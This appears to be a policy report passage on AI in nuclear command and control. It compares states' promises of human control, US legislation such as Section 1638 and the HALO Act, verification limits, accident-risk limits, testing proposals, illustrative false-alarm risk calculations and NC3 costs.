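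Some kinds of restraint do not depend on inspection. A government could require its leader to approve any cyber operation inside another state's NC3, including spying. The leader would then have to weigh the intelligence an operation might gain against how it would look if the other side discovered it during a crisis. This rule would benefit the government even if its rivals did nothing similar.

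Governments could also build on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Other nuclear-armed states could make the same promise and say explicitly that it covers cyber intrusions. A country that received a notice might deny involvement, but it could also quietly remove any code it had planted or warn that someone else was responsible.

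Schneider and colleagues put more weight on making nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) harder to disable, with fewer central hubs and more routes between command posts. Players in their wargame acted boldly when they believed a cyberattack would work and more carefully when they were unsure. A rival facing a network with no obvious weak point would have more reason to doubt that an attack would work, whether or not it had promised not to attack.

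## What promises of human control require

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea. The seven states' statements sound alike, but some cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the work of preparing for that decision and carrying it out.

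### One example, eight promises

The broadest promise dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France said at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed human control more narrowly, over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

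Suppose that during a crisis a language model reads the sensor data and intelligence reports and writes a one-page assessment concluding that an attack is probably under way. The assessment appears on the leader's screen before any officer has checked it. The leader reads it and orders retaliation.

| Commitment | What has to stay human | Does the unchecked assessment breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, if writing the assessment counts as critical |
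| United States, 2026 report to the NPT conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Probably |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Britain, 2022 AI strategy | Political control of the weapons | No |
| China, 2025 white paper | "Ultimate responsibility", and control of the relevant weapons systems | Probably not |
| Russia, 2026 report to the NPT conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | Unclear |
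| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Probably not |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "Meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Perhaps, if the leader had no way to check the page |

A promise that covers only the launch decision is kept as long as a human makes that decision, even if the leader starts a nuclear war because of an AI model's mistake.

If a duty officer had thirty seconds to approve the page before it went to the leader, the three Western governments could say they had kept even the 2022 promise, because a person was involved. Whether that person was in control would depend on what they could see and whether they had time to disagree, and the promise sets no standard for either.

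The word "critical" also leaves room for argument. A government could claim that the model's page was not critical because the leader was also on the phone to the commanders. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that no state had fully spelled out which actions count as critical.

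In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association reads this as reaffirming the 2022 policy, but the new sentence no longer refers to "all actions critical to" those tasks. That could make the promise broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or narrower, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. France's report to the same conference refers back to the 2022 promise.

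Pakistan's position is broader than its entry in the table suggests, because it also endorsed the 2024 *Blueprint for Action* on military AI, an international document that repeats the words about informing and executing. But in its reply to the UN, Pakistan describes human control as a principle that "some states" have committed to, and urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, that term means only the five states the treaty recognises, which do not include Pakistan, so on a strict reading Pakistan supports the principle without quite promising to follow it.

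Russia's position is the hardest to determine. It told the UN that it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. In December 2024, the head of its land-based missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not fully studied the technology. He could revise that judgement, since it concerns today's AI.

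### The Trump–Xi talks of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear attack is a major military operation, so the agreement as he described it would cover a launch. It would not cover the warning or advice that came before. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who presses a button on every software prompt is involved.

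The written Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026), instead reports that Xi called on the two countries to work together against the security risks of AI and to make sure it always remains under human control. It presents this as something they should do, but records a separate agreement to draw up an action plan for their relations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

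An earlier summit, during Xi's visit to Washington in September, did produce a written list, reported in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Nothing on the list concerns human control of nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement is therefore still the clearest commitment between the two countries, although one of the presidents who made it has left office.

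### What American law forbids

The American promise to keep a human in the loop is executive policy, and a president can change it without Congress's approval. Congress passed a narrower version in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

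Section 1638 deals with carrying out the president's order. Software that received the order and fired the missiles without any crew turning a key would plainly conflict with the section. But the principle it protects does not cover informing the president. AI could write the threat assessment, rank the strike options and recommend one without violating that principle, as long as a human carried out the order.

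Even on execution, the section is weaker than a ban. Congress wrote "should not" in a statement of policy, and such statements normally don't carry penalties or block spending. The Pentagon's AI board cannot waive requirements set by law, but this section imposes little that the board would need to waive.

A stronger model already existed in a 2023 bill, introduced by members of both houses, that would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. A spending ban is easier to enforce because officials who ignore it break the law. Congress did not pass the bill, which would have covered only the launch. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey of commitments cites no American statute on the subject later than Section 1638.

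In June 2026, Sen. Adam Schiff introduced a broader bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Most of it concerns conventional weapons that select their own targets, but one clause deals with nuclear launch. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for any action critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions or carrying them out.

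Including "outcome" would extend the ban to gradual, unintended changes, such as officers ceasing to write their own assessments. In the example, the unchecked page would probably breach the ban, but the page an officer approved in thirty seconds probably would not, because a human would still be in the chain.

An exception later in the bill makes even the first answer uncertain. It exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from several parts of the bill, including the ban. A model that writes threat assessments is not a weapon, so the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply to it.

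A good argument against that reading is that such a broad exemption would also make other bans in the same part of the bill nearly meaningless. Those bans cover AI that infers people's religion or emotional state, which weapons have little reason to do. Lawyers could also argue that a tool that only writes text is not an autonomous system. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that names warning and decision support.

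The bill went to the Armed Services Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Turning the promise into rules

As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice. In November, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Most proposals for doing so start by specifying what AI may not do.

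Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable first goal, since no state is thought to operate one yet. The ban might have to cover every drone or missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. A ban that broad would be much harder to accept.

The ban would also need to define "autonomous" carefully. Every guided missile steers itself after launch, and Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, is supposed to cross an ocean without a crew. Negotiators would have to decide whether such weapons count as autonomous if a person chooses the target and orders the launch. The ban would not affect the model in the example, because that model doesn't launch weapons. To restrict models like it, states would need firebreaks between support tools and riskier functions,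 or a list of warning and advisory tasks that software may not do alone.

A rule can instead specify what a person must do, and talks on conventional autonomous weapons offer a starting point. A 2024 UN report on those talks lists what states think operators need: enough information about the system and the situation, room to exercise judgement, and the power to limit, change or interrupt what the system does.

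Some of these abilities are hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Nobody can interrupt a missile after launch, so people have to intervene before then. Su and colleagues also raise the idea of a shutdown mechanism, but switching off a faulty warning model helps only if the crew can still do the job without it.

For the threat assessment in the example, a workable rule might require four things:

1. An officer looks at each sensor's results before reading the model's page.
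2. The officer records their own level of confidence.
3. The briefing tells the leader which parts a model wrote.
4. The officer can hold back or correct the page without a superior's permission.

Some states may not have time for this. When India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could complete these steps in that time. Pakistan could keep a promise of meaningful control only by deciding in advance not to respond until it knew more.

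The HALO Act would require AI-enabled weapon systems to record the data behind each choice of target, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, in enough detail for a later audit. Systems whose algorithms had materially changed would need a new review. The bill also allows, but does not require, tests of whether operators have enough time to use their judgement and can reject a recommendation.

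A similar rule for nuclear warning would let auditors see whether officers were actually checking what they approved. If officers approved almost every page within five seconds, they probably weren't checking. Auditors could also plant errors during exercises. If officers caught only two out of twenty, their approval would be a formality.

Promises of human control require shared definitions, but states define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to software used in technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. A promise to keep AI out of NC3 would therefore mean different things in the two countries.

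Governments could avoid the term by saying which of the steps they have already made public must be performed by a person. India, for example, has said that only a political council can authorise nuclear use and that an executive council provides information for the decision. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches and to judging how serious a threat is.

Governments could publish national declarations on how they use AI in nuclear forces, share safety practices with each other or ask the UN to collect their views on the main risks. These confidence-building measures make a rival's behaviour easier to predict but do not verify its equipment.

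Su and colleagues also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, and think one might be especially useful to India and Pakistan. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could serve this purpose if it reaches military officers at any hour. Rules of conduct could go further than hotlines. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their navies should behave near each other, and in 1989 on how to avoid dangerous military activities. A similar agreement today could cover AI-guided drones near warning radars or submarines.

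Such incidents have already happened. Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Even if every promise in the table had been in force and kept, Russia would still have lost part of its warning system.

Choosing a forum for these promises is awkward because the NPT leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and the UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons concern conventional arms. Su and colleagues consider a new forum unrealistic because the nuclear powers trust each other so little, and recommend using existing meetings on military AI and nuclear risk.

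### Why outsiders cannot check

A promise of human control, like a ban on hacking, is hard to verify because inspectors would need access to a state's most secret computers. With that access, they might also learn what the state's sensors miss and how to fool those sensors, so no nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival's inspectors in.

Inspectors who got in would see only what the state chose to show them. A second, automated system in another bunker might give no outward sign that it exists. Even after the Cold War, former Soviet officials disagreed about whether their country had deployed an automatic trigger for Perimetr, its system for retaliating without the leader.

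Software is also easy to change. If a product can run with or without an analyst, like the threat-analysis software the Pentagon requested in September 2026, someone could remove the human step by changing a setting after inspectors leave. A state could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the program. A match would show that the copy they examined was unchanged, but not that the military was using that copy.

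The human part is no easier to verify. Inspectors may see from the code that an officer has to click "approve", but not whether the officer reads the page first. If the system uses a learned model, they might have the complete program and still be unable to tell how it would behave in a crisis.

A government's own auditors have a much better chance than its rivals of verifying a promise of human control, because they can hold the necessary clearances and come back without notice. They could examine the records, run tests with planted errors and report to the legislature in secret. Rivals would have to settle for weaker evidence, such as published procedures or an exercise their officers could watch on a mock-up with invented data. This evidence would show them how the human check was meant to work and roughly how long it took.

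### Whether an unverifiable promise is worth having

Sceptics think leaders give up nothing by making the promise, because none would hand the launch decision to a machine anyway. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, came close to conceding this in 2024 when he said that the statement with China did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). He called human control over the decision "a good place to start", The Edge Singapore reported.

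Some experts argue that, without benchmarks and rules, commitments to human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety". A government might point to its promise when asked about AI in warning systems, even though the promise does not cover those systems. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons fear that praising human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their concern led the United States to leave the principle out of its 2023 declaration on military AI.

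The sceptics are probably right about most leaders, but history is less reassuring than they suggest. Soviet designers planned a version of Perimetr that could have launched without officers, and two American writers proposed an automated system in 2019. A leader who fears being killed in a first strike, or wants to make a threat more believable, has a reason to automate. A public promise would make automating more embarrassing and somewhat harder to use as a threat, because the leader would have to admit breaking the promise.

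Supporters of the promise expect it to work mainly through habit and design. Su and colleagues describe human control as an implicit norm among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Once human control is official policy, an engineer can write a human step into the requirements for a new system, and an officer who objects to removing that step can cite the policy.

The promise's wording seems to have spread. The phrase about informing and executing appeared in the three governments' 2022 paper, then in the Pentagon's nuclear review that October, the international *Blueprint* in 2024, the Trump administration's 2026 report and the HALO Act. It survived a change of president, which many arms control policies do not. But no public example shows a military redesigning or rejecting a system because of the promise, so its effect on design remains a reasonable guess.

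The two sides are partly arguing about different promises. A government gives up almost nothing by promising to keep the launch decision human. Promising to keep people in control of everything critical to informing that decision could require it to give up much more, because this would limit the warning and decision-support tools that militaries most want. However, this broader promise also requires little if nobody defines "critical".

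Cheating also matters less here than it does with missile limits. A state that cuts its arsenal while its rival secretly builds more ends up weaker, but a state whose officers check a model's assessments is better protected against its own false alarms, whatever its rival does. A false alarm in the rival's automated system could still lead to a real attack, but the state would not reduce that danger by removing its own officers.

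## Comparing the options by risk and cost

A promise of human control sets no limit on how often a mistake may lead to a launch. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that nuclear-armed states agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below a set level, for example 1 in 10 million a year, whatever mix of people, ordinary software and AI they use. The Federation of American Scientists would instead have the American government test each use of AI separately, and Austin Long compares AI with the military's current system.

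### A maximum chance of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan took their idea from civil nuclear power. American regulators used to tell reactor builders mainly which safety features to install. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study began to calculate how likely accidents were, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The commission compares this kind of rule to requiring a parachute to open above 5,000 feet while letting the manufacturer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

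For NC3, analysts would draw an event tree that starts with a fault, such as a false missile warning from a model. Each branch gives the chance that a safeguard, such as a backup system or an officer's check of the original sensor data, catches the error. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives the risk from that fault, and adding the risks from all starting faults gives the total. If the total is above the limit, the government has to remove a risky component or strengthen the safeguards.

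An officer who approves everything can satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, but would make it harder to stay under a limit on accidental launches. That limit would also apply to a system without AI.

Most of the data needed to calculate the risk of each option do not exist. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves thousands of times, but nobody can repeatedly test how a president decides under attack. Even counting software faults would help little. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) cites an error rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing, so a program with ten million lines would contain 1,000 to 5,000 errors. That figure does not show which errors, if any, could produce a false attack. Enemy hackers are a further problem because, unlike ordinary equipment faults, they might time a failure for a crisis.

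The historical record is too short to show that the risk of an accidental launch is very low. It would take about 30 million years without one to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below 1 in 10 million a year. The 80 years or so since 1945 show only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 27 a year, if it stayed constant. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that smaller Cold War conflicts never grew into a war between great powers because of "sometimes barely successful" management of a high risk, not because the risk was low.

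To get better estimates of the risk, Congress paid for a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the study grew out of Martin Hellman's proposal that scientific bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. The National Academies described the same obstacles: little direct evidence, and intelligent enemies who adapt. When analysts lack data on frequencies, they can use Bayesian methods, which combine the available data with expert judgement, but the answer then depends heavily on the experts.

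Officials who wanted a particular answer could easily get it by changing the assumptions. In an event tree with five safeguards, assuming that each one fails once in 30 times instead of once in 10 makes the calculated risk 243 times smaller. If the assumptions were secret, outsiders could not challenge them.

The limit can also conflict with Saltini and Pan's broader goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. If the present risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, a tool that halved it would meet the goal but still leave the system far above the limit. If the present risk were 1 in 100 million a year, a tool that doubled it would fail to meet the goal, even though the risk would stay well within the limit.

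Setting a risk limit also means choosing a number. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety frameworks fail to answer "How safe is safe enough?", a question engineers have faced since the early days of nuclear power. For a war that would kill 100 million people, a risk of 1 in 10 million a year means an average of ten deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000. If all nine nuclear-armed states were at Saltini and Pan's limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

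Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think states should still try, because the attempt would expose the weakness of promises about human control. Drawing the tree would also have a practical benefit, because engineers would have to list every safeguard and work out which ones a single fault could defeat. They can do that even if they don't trust the final number.

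### Testing each use of AI

The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a standard risk assessment of AI in NC3. Several defence and nuclear agencies would write it, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's central AI office would carry it out. The assessment could cover:

- how often a model presents false information as fact, under a wide range of realistic conditions;
- how operators use the model, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
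- how the model and its operators cope with simulated attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

This is much easier than estimating the chance of nuclear war, because testers can repeat these trials many times. The military has sensor recordings for the first kind of test, but many are secret, so the companies that build the models may not be able to use them. The second kind needs warning officers to spend time in simulators, and no public results exist for NC3. At the Federation's 2026 roundtable, participants thought testing was lagging behind the development of new uses and doubted that the ordinary process for buying software would be good enough.

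The proposal does not say what score a model must reach. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, suggests basing thresholds on the model's technical properties, where the military uses it, and how much human control and backup there is. Above all, Saltini wants no AI failure ever to lead to a catastrophe. No model connected to missile warning could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since some chain of failures is always possible. The standard works better as a design rule that no AI failure should be enough by itself to cause a launch.

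Officials could save testers' time by screening out the worst ideas first. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives six signs that a use is less risky:

1. Mistakes would have minor consequences.
2. Companies already use AI for something similar.
3. People have time to review the output.
4. Evaluators can check the output against a clear right answer.
5. The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
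6. Some independent mechanism can limit the damage from a failure.

Predictive maintenance shows most of these signs, while recommending a response to an attack shows very few. Lin warns against putting the six on a single scale, and a simple count could mislead. For example, software that updates cryptographic keys has close commercial equivalents and an output that is easy to check, but a mistake could still leave crews unable to verify an order.

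The government could use tests like these to judge whether an AI tool was acceptable, but not whether a new radar or a better procedure would reduce the risk more.

### Comparing AI with the present system

Long ranks AI uses by comparing them with current practice, which includes tired officers and faulty chips. This is fairer to AI than comparing it with a system that never fails, and it requires less information. Evaluators can test whether a tool halves the number of false alarms that pass the first check without knowing the true risk of nuclear war.

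Comparing the options requires the error rates of the existing warning system and an AI model under the same conditions. The military presumably has records of its recent alarms, but the best public figures are from 1979 and 1980. Running a model alongside the existing system would show the model's error rate.

An AI system's response to the false attack warning of November 1979 would have depended on how engineers connected it. Lin argues that a system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because realistic exercise data look like a real attack. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, so a model with direct access to them, and not just to the data on NORAD's displays, could have identified the mismatch.

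A tool can also improve on the present system and still be a poor choice. If a model would cut false alarms by 20 percent and a separate test computer would cut them by half, the government should buy the computer first. It should compare each tool with the best available alternative, including the option of buying both.

### An illustrative calculation

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, to study how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They estimated the frequency of crises and false alarms from public information.

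A much simpler version multiplies three factors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten serious alarms a year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the officers' checks, and the leader launches after 1 in 100 of those that pass. The risk of a launch is then 1 in 10,000 a year.

Only the first number has much public evidence to support it. Hart and Goldwater's count for 1979 and 1980 averages about 100 conferences a year on possible threats, and officers escalated about three of them each year. Ten moderately serious alarms a year is therefore plausible.

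| Illustrative change | Alarms a year | Chance that each survives checking | Chance that the leader then launches | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Launch notices and repairs halve the alarms | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| An independent sensor halves the alarms that survive | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A policy of waiting for impact cuts launches to a tenth | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
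| An AI tool halves the alarms that survive but doubles the chance of launch | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

Cyber defence, separate test computers and launch notices mainly reduce the number of alarms. Independent sensors, manual checks and intelligence about an enemy's preparations help catch false alarms. Longer deadlines, a "wait" option and a policy of riding out an attack make the leader less likely to launch. Training the leader could make a launch more or less likely. An article in War on the Rocks warned that intensive training for a prompt launch after a surprise attack could make an unnecessary nuclear war more likely.

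The table omits coded locks, the two-person rule and certification of first use because they prevent launches not caused by false alarms. A limit on accidental launch would need a separate calculation for unauthorised use and would not count a president's deliberate but reckless first strike.

The AI tool in the last row brings no benefit, even though it works well, because leaders become more willing to launch when an alarm gets through. That reaction would be sensible. If the tool halves the number of false alarms and still passes on every real attack, each alarm that gets through is about twice as likely to be real. But a president who became twice as willing to launch would exactly cancel the benefit. A better radar could have the same effect, so evaluators should test how leaders respond to any new check, whether or not it uses AI. Waiting for impact largely avoids the problem because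 the leader no longer relies on the warning alone.

Lin points out that the tool's risk also depends on the country's forces, and that a wrong warning would do less harm in a state without vulnerable silo-based missiles.

Yearly averages can hide when the danger occurs. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues write that during a crisis between the United States and Russia, a report from one sensor system would be enough for a high-confidence assessment of attack. Officers would also treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack if they presumed that hostile action had caused it. Suppose that for one week a year, alarms are ten times as likely to survive checking and the leader is ten times as likely to launch. That week would add a risk of about 1 in 5,000, twice the risk of the other 51 weeks combined. A measure that works only in calm periods would then leave most of the year's risk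 in place.

Barrett and colleagues considered moving each side's missile submarines further from the other's borders and lowering alert levels for part of the time. Both measures reduced the risk of a mistaken war in the model. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which summarised the work, cautioned against recommending either measure before studying its effect on deliberate war.

Reaching Saltini and Pan's limit from the starting point in the table would take a thousandfold reduction, such as a tenfold improvement in each of the three factors.

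### What NC3 costs

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that NC3 will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034, with $78 billion for early warning, $41 billion for communications, and $35 billion for command and control. About half of the total, $79 billion, is for modernisation, and the rest is for running and maintaining the systems. The office assumes that every programme stays within its planned budget.

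The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projection for this spending rose from $58 billion in 2017 to $94 billion in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises*. Some of the increase comes from inflation and the later starting dates, and some from the Space Force's plan for many more warning satellites.

The budget office does not list AI, leaders' training or fail-safe reviews separately, and there seem to be no reliable public totals for any of them. As a rough guide to scale, a review that employed 50 specialists for two years, at $400,000 each per year, would cost $40 million, or about one dollar in every 3,850 of the NC3 total. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for its new airborne command post in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

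### Money, testers and attention

Large equipment programmes compete for money. The Congressional Budget Office expects nuclear programmes to take up 13.2 percent of the Pentagon's acquisition budget in 2031, and warns that competition among programmes will force difficult choices. Paying for a new satellite constellation could plausibly delay a command aircraft.

If the government neglects the cheaper measures, such as a fail-safe review or a set of exercises for the president, a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for one year. NC3's average annual cost is roughly 1.4 percent of that, and the cheaper measures would cost a negligible share.

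Nobody outside the government can tell whether AI takes money from sensors or communications, because AI spending is scattered among other programmes. Congress could find out fairly easily by asking for AI, training and testing to appear as separate items in the NC3 budget. It already created a single budget category for NC3 in the defence act for fiscal 2024 and requires an annual assessment of that budget.

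Testing capacity is probably scarcer than money. Suppose one security-cleared team takes three months to evaluate a new version, and the military uses five AI tools that are each updated monthly. The military would need 15 teams to keep up with 60 versions a year. Those teams would take the few people who understand both AI and nuclear operations away from other safety work. Updating each tool once a year would cut the requirement to two teams, so the pace of updates affects other safety work more than the decision to use AI does.

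Political attention is harder to measure. Recent defence acts have dealt in turn with fail-safe reviews, cyber defence of NC3 and AI. In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Nothing in this record suggests that interest in AI has displaced the older subjects. The president's time is limited, however, so a demonstration of a new AI display takes time away from practising for a false alarm unless one exercise combines the two.

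### The measures side by side

The ratings below are rough judgements, because most of these measures have no published price and few have had a controlled trial. A "low" cost means probably less than $100 million over ten years, and a "high" cost means more than $1 billion.

| Measure | Failure addressed | Strength of evidence | Cost | Main side effect | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising false alarms with leaders | A hasty launch on a false warning | Weak: training reduced some errors in aviation, but nobody has tested it on presidents | Low, but takes leaders' time | Badly designed drills could make launching a habit | Complements: a model could invent unexpected scenarios |
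| Putting "wait" on the list of options | A leader who overlooks restraint | Moderate: survey experiments | Low | An enemy might doubt that the leader would retaliate | Undermines, if software ranks the options and plays down waiting |
| Certification of first use by other officials | An impulsive or unlawful order | Weak: sound reasoning but no trial | Low | Delay, and doubts among allies | Undermines, if everyone relies on the same model's assessment |
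| Waiting for impact before retaliating | A launch on a false warning | Strong in logic, untested in practice | Low to adopt, high if it requires tougher communications | Silos and leaders may not survive | Undermines, if a rival's AI can find submarines |
| Two-person rule, coded locks and staff screening | Unauthorised use | Moderate: locks block crews without codes, but the Minot checks failed together | Low to moderate | Could block a legitimate order | Complements screening, but undermines the two-person rule if both people trust the same software |
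| Fail-safe reviews | Weaknesses that insiders have missed | Moderate: the first review led to locks on submarines | Low | A leak would help an enemy | Complements: AI can look for software flaws |
| Independent sensors and separate test systems | False warnings | Strong: comparing sources exposed the American computer errors | Low for test systems, high for satellites | Leaders may trust surviving alarms too much | Complements tracking, but undermines independence if one model merges the data |
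| Analysts' list of attack preparations | Misreading an ambiguous alarm | Weak: no public trial | Low | Analysts may mistake precautions for preparations | Could partly replace the analysts |
| Launch notices and hotlines | Mistaking a harmless launch for an attack | Moderate: a missing notice contributed to the 1995 alarm | Low | An attacker could use a notice as cover | Complements, though simple software can match notices to launches |
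| Isolation, manual fallback and other cyber defences | False or missing warning data | Moderate: testers found basic flaws in other weapons | Moderate to high | Security checks could delay an order | Complements offline testing, but adds a new target if it runs in the warning chain |
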